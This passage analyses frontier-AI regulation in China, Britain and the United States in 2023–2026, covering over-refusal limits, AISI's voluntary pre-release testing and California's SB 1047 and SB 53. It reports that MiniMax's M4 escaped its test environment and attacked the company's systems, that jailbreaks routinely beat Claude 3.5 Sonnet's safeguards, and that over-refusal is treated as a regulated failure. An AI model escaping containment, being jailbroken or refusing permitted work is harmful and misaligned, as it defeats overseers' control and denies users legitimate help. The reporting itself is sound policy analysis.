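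The limit works as an indirect legal cap on over-refusal. The main text of the 2025 standard requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and adds that "all other questions shall be answered". The 95% and 5% figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the label GB/T means the standard is recommended. The figures get their force from the filing process, which the standard supports and in which the regulator can withhold acceptance. Zou and Zhang describe the 2024 version as mandatory. A company would be taking a risk if it ignored either figure, but neither has the status of an article of law.

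The cap also covers a narrow range of subjects. Those listed for the permitted questions are closely related to politics and discrimination, where an anxious developer would be most likely to make a model refuse too much. The questions need not include chemistry or computer security, so a model could refuse many harmless requests in those fields and still pass.

The provider also writes the questions. It may train on some of its test material, since the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model. A good score could then partly reflect training on similar questions. The regulator also questions the model itself through the test accounts, which gives some protection against this.

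Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, or their subsidiaries, were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so the drafters included people who knew how the tests would burden their own firms. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese firms compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

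### What the content rules do to capability

In an essay, Qi made the best-developed case that Chinese content rules weaken Chinese models. Qi argued that models learn from a wide range of text and may perform worse if the rules make developers remove a large part of it. Qi also repeated another writer's suggestion that the models would become less helpful and less honest, and expected some users to avoid Chinese chatbots for fear of generating something illegal, which would leave developers with less revenue and less feedback.

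All of this was conjecture, since Qi tested no models and wrote a few months after the Interim Measures took effect, when the technical requirements were still a draft. Qi acknowledged that a slowdown was not inevitable and that regulators might soften the requirements.

The final standard contains a rule that could have the effect Qi described. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not collect anything from that source. If 60,000 of a forum's million posts break the rules, for example, the provider must give up the other 940,000 as well, although it could have filtered out the bad ones. An early draft of the technical requirements had called for a formal blacklist of such sources. ChinAI notes that later drafts dropped the blacklist and counts this as a concession to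 industry. But a provider still can't use a source that fails the check, so the change may have reduced paperwork more than it increased the data available.

How much capability a model loses depends on what the excluded sources contain. Excluding political forums would do little harm to its programming ability but could leave it ignorant of recent Chinese history. Excluding a large foreign website that also has a lot of technical discussion would be more serious. To measure the loss, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the excluded sources and one without, and compare them on several subjects. Measuring the effect of refusal training takes less compute, since the developer already has the model from before that training and can give both versions the same questions.

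Chinese models have kept improving under the filing and content rules since 2023. This is weaker evidence, but it counts against the most pessimistic forecasts of the rules' effects. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched its M4 model on 3 December 2026. *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a hands-on review by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, found it better overall than any earlier Chinese model. The review rated it level with the leading American models GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5 in front-end web programming, but weaker at modelling human faces.

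However, political content rules would probably do little damage to a model's programming ability, and nobody can compare M4 with a version built without those rules. Where Chinese models trail American ones, other causes also contribute, including American controls on advanced chips.

### New rules and voluntary limits, 2025 to 2026

The next dispute over cost concerned companion chatbots. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for "human-like" AI services, partly to protect minors. One article would bar providers from training on users' conversations without their separate consent. Under the existing standard, providers may collect this data by default if users can switch collection off within four clicks.

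In a critical commentary translated by ChinAI, Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, argued that the draft imposed very high compliance obligations and predicted that AI companies would jointly object. Chen He wrote that good training data is already scarce and that developers use conversations to fine-tune their models. Chen He showed the data setting in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether readers would agree if the request appeared as soon as they opened the app. Most people probably wouldn't, so the companies would lose much of this data. The argument implies that the draft would weaken models as well as add compliance work, but Chen He did not estimate how much worse the models would become.

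The draft would also require training data to reflect core socialist values. ChinAI predicted that the CAC would weaken this requirement because it would be very hard to enforce, and both ChinAI and Chen He cited the 2023 changes as a precedent. By this time Chinese companies had reason to treat a first draft as negotiable.

The industry ministry has been developing its own test. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped draft. It will examine content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, but over-refusal is not one of its headings. The state is organising the project and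 wants it to help companies comply with the rules, but the recruitment notice only invited participation and did not require anyone to use the benchmark.

Outsiders cannot see much of the testing that already takes place. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

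Any of these models that reached the Chinese public as a chatbot should still have gone through a filing, which includes internal tests and questioning by officials. Providers must show their results to the regulator, but the transparency duties in the national standard do not include publishing them. Chinese regulators and companies probably hold hundreds of measurements of over-refusal, made by roughly the same method, that researchers cannot use to work out how much the rules reduce the models' capabilities.

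The standard's 31 risks also do not explicitly include some of the dangers that most worry people who study frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In December 2026, two Chinese companies set their own limits in these areas.

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company known for its open-weight models, published a risk policy on 3 December. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.) The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, DeepSeek will place each model in one of three tiers, separately for each kind of risk:

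- Models less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model can go out after the usual assessment.
- Models that match or exceed it, but remain below the frontier, need further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- For models at or above the frontier, DeepSeek will release the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek will test open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its own website, because people who download a model don't get those filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it may pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix. The company has therefore accepted in principle that safety may delay its releases and make its models less capable.

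The tiers are relative, so much of the cost should be temporary. A model that needs special approval today will drop into the lowest tier once someone else releases a stronger open-weight model. But a developer trying to build the world's best open-weight model will keep landing in the middle tier or above.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes DeepSeek's policy as internal, and the company's ethics committee enforces it. The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It must approve any open-weight release in the top two tiers. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. The state may have had some influence on the policy's form, since the Communist Party and the government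 issued guidelines on science and technology ethics in 2022.

MiniMax went further with M4 by restricting some capabilities in the public version, and said that it would offer them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The company said that in its tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known weaknesses, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined flaws to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems.

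Ma quotes Liu Wei, a laboratory director at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as calling the companies' tighter rules "self-initiated". The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that has an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible and would be unlikely to report private pressure from officials. But no published Chinese rule appears to have required MiniMax to hold these capabilities back. MiniMax also delayed the open-weight version of M4, promising it a few weeks after the launch, so customers could use the model through the company's service before anyone could download it.

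## Britain's voluntary testing in place of a law, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek and MiniMax added voluntary limits to binding rules. Britain had no binding safety rules specifically for frontier models, and the government relied on developers' cooperation.

In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Conservative government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five general principles. It created no new duties for developers. Ministers wrote that rigid and onerous requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. This was a prediction, since Britain had no such rules at the time. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also argued for waiting because governments did not yet understand the technology well enough to write sensible laws about it.

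The following week Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. He also launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to do the testing for Britain. In February 2024 his government wrote that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood.

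### What happens in a test

AISI has no statutory procedure. A test before release usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer gives AISI access to the model, and chooses when to do this and which versions to share.
2. AISI's staff measure what the model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and compare it with models already on the market. They also try to get around its safeguards.
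3. AISI gives its findings to the developer, and sometimes publishes a summary later.
4. The developer decides whether to fix the faults, postpone the launch or go ahead. AISI cannot stop it.

Developers were slow to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only main company that had given AISI anything close to access before release. By the end of that year, AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its American counterpart, now called CAISI.

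The first of these joint tests was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. On AISI's apprentice-level hacking challenges, Sonnet succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best model used for comparison. Both institutes also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and found that these routinely worked. Weak safeguards were common at the time. The institutes told Anthropic their findings before the launch, but the decision to launch was Anthropic's alone, and it went ahead.

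The second test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. It solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

The institutes published their report on Sonnet four weeks after its launch, and the one on o1 after 13 days, so customers could not use the findings when the models first came out. The reports say that testing was done over a limited period but don't give the number of days, so they don't show whether either launch was delayed.

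AISI later got deeper access to some systems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that AISI had begun testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May. The testers could use a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and they saw details of the safeguards that OpenAI had not made public. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, some of which led to engineering fixes. An outside tester with only a customer's account would have found it harder to tell which part of the system had failed.

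### The postponed bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election that July, it repeatedly put them off.

| Date | What ministers said in public | What newspapers reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but listed no AI bill | The press had expected a bill |
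| November 2024 | Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would come in 2025 and make the voluntary testing agreements binding | |
| February 2025 | The government said it was still committed to legislation | The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported a delay to stay in line with the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | | The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, also covering copyright, and that it was at least a year away |
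| Autumn 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" | Journalists and lawyers questioned his reasons |

In public, ministers mostly talked about growth and the need for evidence. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that AI should be "tested" before it is regulated (Barfield, 2025, *The global race for AI*). His government had just published an action plan for AI that took a more balanced view of regulation. According to the plan, good regulation could speed up the adoption of AI, and ineffective regulation could hold it back in crucial sectors.

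The claim about Washington came from unnamed sources. It is plausible, because Britain had joined the United States that month in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The same report mentioned a fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. But no minister gave either as the official reason for postponing the bill. The government also did not publish a draft in 2024 or 2025, so nobody could estimate the cost of compliance, as the European Commission's contractors had done for the AI Act.

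Narayan gave new reasons at the Labour conference in autumn 2026, when campaigners were calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

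John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that uses unlicensed material usually risks a civil claim, not prosecution. A larger weakness in Narayan's argument is that British people and companies would still use American and Chinese frontier models even if nobody could build one in Britain. The promised law was meant to deal with the developers of such models.

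### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Commentators saw the change as a gesture towards the Trump administration, which disliked the language of AI safety, while Kyle presented it as a way to protect the public. AISI gained no new powers, and because it had already been testing for hacking and biological risks, its work on new models could continue much as before.

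In October 2025 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, proposed "AI Growth Labs", in which companies could try out AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport while regulators temporarily switched off or adjusted particular rules. Officials would supervise the trials and could end them. The proposal targeted older laws that hindered AI products and did not concern AISI's tests of frontier models.

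Ministers supported the plan with an OECD estimate that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gives the full range as 0.4 to 1.3 points. The estimate doesn't show how much of that gain existing rules were preventing, the figure needed to justify relaxing them.

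### Washington's request, autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing a model before release. Anthropic had limited the model to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

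On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5's release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

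A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were protected before the companies shared the models with partners. Limiting early access makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked before anyone had fixed them. The second reason was simply that "they're American companies". Neither reason is evidence that testing by AISI had caused a leak, and the official did not claim that it had.

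The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision. According to Reuters' summary of the report, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the administration. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the American reasons for the change are unclear. Reuters noted that the administration seemed to be softening its general opposition to safety requirements. Two days before the Telegraph's report, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

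The minister, Narayan, gave the British account in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan 2026). Narayan credited several weeks of work with the developers and the US government, including talks at the United Nations and at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. The minister wrote that the government had worked to "retain" access, and did not mention that AISI had lost any. The only model the statement names as then under test is Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the statement alone does not establish that AISI had received the models it had missed.

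*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The disruption lasted longer, since AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, 32 days before the Telegraph's report.

The missed access mattered more for Mythos 5.1 than for models on general sale. AISI can test those models as a customer, though without the special versions and private information that a developer can provide. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer, because only the chosen American organisations had access to it.

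### Consent and the order of testing

Before September, the obvious risk in voluntary testing was that a developer would refuse. The autumn dispute added the risk that a developer might be willing but its own government might object. The White House, like Britain, had only made a request. But, as Stan notes, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners earlier in the year, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously. Britain had no comparable way to put pressure on Anthropic.

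The order of testing also affects delay. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days allowed by a US order of June 2026, and AISI needs 14. Testing takes 30 days if they work at the same time, but 44 if AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish. In that case, the developer must either postpone its launch by another two weeks or release the model before AISI has finished. A commercial developer will usually be tempted to release early, and nothing in British law prevents it.

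A British law might not have solved the problem in September. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give American developers a reason to cooperate. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a ban on selling it to them would not have put pressure on the company. If a model were meant for general sale, a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could launch it later in Britain, and British customers would have to wait for it.

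### The arguments for voluntary testing

Supporters of the British method can argue that it places little burden on developers. AISI fits its work into the developer's schedule and cannot hold up a launch, so testing causes a delay only if the developer accepts it. No published figure shows how long such delays last.

Comparing launch dates between countries does not show how much AISI's tests delay models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction". AISI's tests are unlikely to explain much of the British figure, because a test before a worldwide launch delays the model as much in America as in Britain.

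The evidence for AISI's technical ability is better. Narayan reports that it employs more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests. They also say it has attracted skilled people who could earn more in the private sector. The number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed, but OpenAI's account of its fixes suggests that at least some of the work made products safer.

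Making testing voluntary may have helped AISI gain the access it has. A company that shares a model voluntarily can show testers an unfinished safeguard and ask them to break it. If the testers could fine the company or block its product, its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law required. This is a reasonable argument, but Britain has never made testing compulsory, so the two approaches can't be compared there.

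### The arguments against it

The Commons committee examined the same system and found it inadequate. In its report, published on 18 November 2026, the committee praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to get access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment.

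The autumn dispute is direct evidence of the first problem, and the slow start in 2024 is an earlier example. There is less public evidence of the third. The test of Sonnet shows that a launch could go ahead after AISI had broken a model's safeguards, but the published report does not show that AISI wanted Anthropic to wait. If AISI has ever advised a company against a release and been ignored, the disagreement may have stayed private.

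Access can also be partial. In Parliament on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) does not name the evaluator. Companies can have good reasons to redact such material, which may help attackers or competitors, but under a voluntary system they also decide how much to remove.

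### Powers through the Cyber Bill

After the dispute, the government looked for new powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill already before Parliament that sets security duties for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could cover AI cyber risks and loss of control, and promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". His advice to developers that could not control a model's risks was "do not release the system", but he had no power to order it.

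A week later the government tabled an amendment. Smith, who opposes it, writes that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower purpose of helping the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Much of the amendment's practical effect would depend on the secondary legislation and industry consultation that would follow.

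According to Smith, the bill could apply to a developer when an energy company or data centre uses its model. That trigger is different from the launch of a new model, so it is unclear whether AISI would gain a right to test models before release. A month after the amendment appeared, the committee still listed the lack of such powers as a gap.

The complaint about cost returned in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). Carla Baker, who directs British policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, welcomed the government's focus on detecting threats and reporting incidents but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". The article includes no estimate from her of the burden. Richard Wainwright of Okta, another security company, wanted the government to go further and consider kill switches for AI agents.

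Burnham made AI safety a much higher priority on 30 November. He told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI and set out principles including independent checks on how developers manage risk, possibly by experts working inside their laboratories. AISI had warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His government plans to seek an international agreement on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

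In the accompanying announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the Cyber Bill and mentioned £500 million for a group of projects including frontier AI testing. It did not mention a separate bill for frontier models. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

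## American rules repealed, vetoed or softened, 2023 to early 2026

Unlike Britain, the United States imposed a binding duty on frontier developers, through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It dropped the duty less than fifteen months later. California nearly adopted a much stricter law in 2024 and passed a milder one a year later.

### What the 2023 order cost developers

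Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Department of Commerce about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), and how they were secured;
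- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and what the company had done in response.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

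Almost all of the reporting duty's cost was compliance cost, because the duty did not require a company to wait for an answer before releasing its model or to make the model refuse anything.

The Commerce Department sent companies a first compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed quarterly reports that September. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the quarterly reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. Split among five, it is 1,000 hours each. At an assumed $150 an hour, the reports would have cost the industry $750,000 a year, less than 1% of the likely cost of training a single model above the thresholds.

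Industry groups still objected. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, called quarterly reporting "too heavy a burden". It asked for reports once or twice a year, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) warned that the thresholds could burden open-source projects. Omaar wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which also produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act. But Commerce expected the rule to affect only well-resourced technology companies. The computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so an open-source project would have had to be very large to be covered.

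### Repeal, and the tests that survived it

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and about three months after comments on the reporting rule had closed. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which described earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It required officials to find and undo measures taken under the old order, and to write an action plan. A White House summary called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Neither document estimated the burden, and the government's own figure of 5,000 hours does not support the description. Companies may have worried more that officials would later use the reports to justify restrictions, but the burden of those restrictions would have come from a different rule.

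The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It described a race for global dominance, with China as the main rival, and said AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy". It did not estimate how much safety rules had slowed American companies.

Voluntary testing before release continued. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give it access to new models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security". CAISI nevertheless kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also became responsible for opposing foreign rules that it considered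 burdensome for American companies.

The administration dropped the mandatory quarterly survey but kept the voluntary tests, in which government experts attack unreleased models. The tests probably take more of a company's staff time than the survey, so the administration seems to have objected more to compulsion than to the amount of work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an order of June 2026 revived some tasks similar to those in Biden's order but, like that order, did not require licensing.

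### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have placed duties on a developer at each stage:

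1. Before training, it would have to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with sensitive parts removed.
2. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. It would have to record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
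3. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.
4. Every year it would have to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2026, and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Companies renting out computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. For the most serious violations, developers could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

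The ban on release could have been the most burdensome provision, because a developer that couldn't reduce a risk would have had to hold back a finished product indefinitely. But the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a permit, and would have been held liable if a court later found it had been careless. A cautious company might have waited longer than the law required because the meaning of "unreasonable" was uncertain.

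### The claims of cost

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version from June, includes two complaints from opponents that were specific enough for legislators to act on. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) pointed out that developers could escape most duties by showing that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but had to show this before training it. Because no one can test a model before it exists, CalChamber called this a "catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. The committee agreed that the demand was confusing and removed the exemption. Every covered developer would then have to do a risk assessment, without having to judge a model that did not yet exist.

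The other complaint was about open-weight models. CalChamber argued that developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers and might be liable for what strangers did with them. The committee dealt with the first problem by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled.

The second was harder. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model that someone else had modified, unless that person used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it, which is 30% of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe when modified within that limit. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). According to OpenAI, further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behaviour. For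 a model like GPT-4, the bill's limit would have allowed about 20 million times as many tokens.

A developer can monitor such changes if it keeps its weights private, because customers have to make them through its service, but not if it publishes the weights. The final bill required only "reasonable care" to prevent harm, but it kept the 30% limit until a state agency chose another. It was therefore reasonable to fear that some companies would stop publishing their largest models. Nobody estimated how many would, or what researchers and smaller firms would lose.

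The committee replied that the requirements were "not onerous". They applied only to models costing over $100 million, and the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. The European Commission had made the same business-as-usual argument for the AI Act. It is more convincing here because the companies were few and rich, and several had published their own safety policies. The bill would still have added costs by making those policies enforceable in court.

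The developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic, which would have had the same duties, wrote that month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain.

Neither side estimated the cost of compliance. The $100 million that supporters cited covered only training, not safety work. The committee noted that the threshold was about ten times the computing power used for any existing model. Even if compliance had cost $5 million, that would have been at most 5% of the computing bill for a covered model. Delay or lawsuits could have cost much more, but no one could calculate how much.

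Amendments also reduced the risk of delay. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill required a yearly audit instead, so a busy auditor could not hold up a launch.

### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to how the bill decided what to regulate (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting. He wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

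His first objection is an argument for covering more models, which would have increased the total burden. The second resembles the argument France, Germany and Italy made in 2023 for regulating uses instead of models. It has some merit, but a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant.

Newsom warned against curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he gave no estimate of the bill's effect on them. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

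CalChamber (2024) thanked Governor Gavin Newsom for the veto and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had given up the country's most promising chance to set responsible guardrails. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that companies including OpenAI had lobbied hard against the bill, so their complaints may have mattered more than the veto message shows. The message is only weak evidence that capability costs decided the veto.

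### Which duties came back

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A working group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing the first bill.

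New York's legislature passed a fairly strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing power | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
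| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No, but developers must follow their own plan | No, but developers must follow their own plan |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | In the June 2025 version, then removed |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
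| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The provisions that could have stopped a launch disappeared, leaving those that mainly require a company to write things down. SB 53 sets no minimum safety level for models; a large developer sets its own risk thresholds and explains how it will respond when a model crosses them. It must publish a report on each new model, but may do so on the day of release and as part of the technical document that many companies already issue. The law should therefore cause little delay, and it requires no change that would make a model less capable.

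For a first serious violation involving a model that cost $150 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed the state to fine a company up to $15 million, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

The evidence that opponents weakened the text is much stronger than the evidence that they caused the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, instead of publishing them.

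The raised threshold lowered costs for smaller developers. A company with revenue of $300 million that trained a very large model would have had all the duties under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it only has to publish a short report and meet a few other duties, such as reporting incidents. The lower fine is harder to justify as relief from compliance costs, because it mostly reduces the cost of breaking the law.

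The Chamber of Progress and CalChamber had both opposed SB 1047. When the committee wrote, the Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53 and CalChamber wanted further amendments to it, though some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Anthropic supported SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

### Federal attempts to override the states

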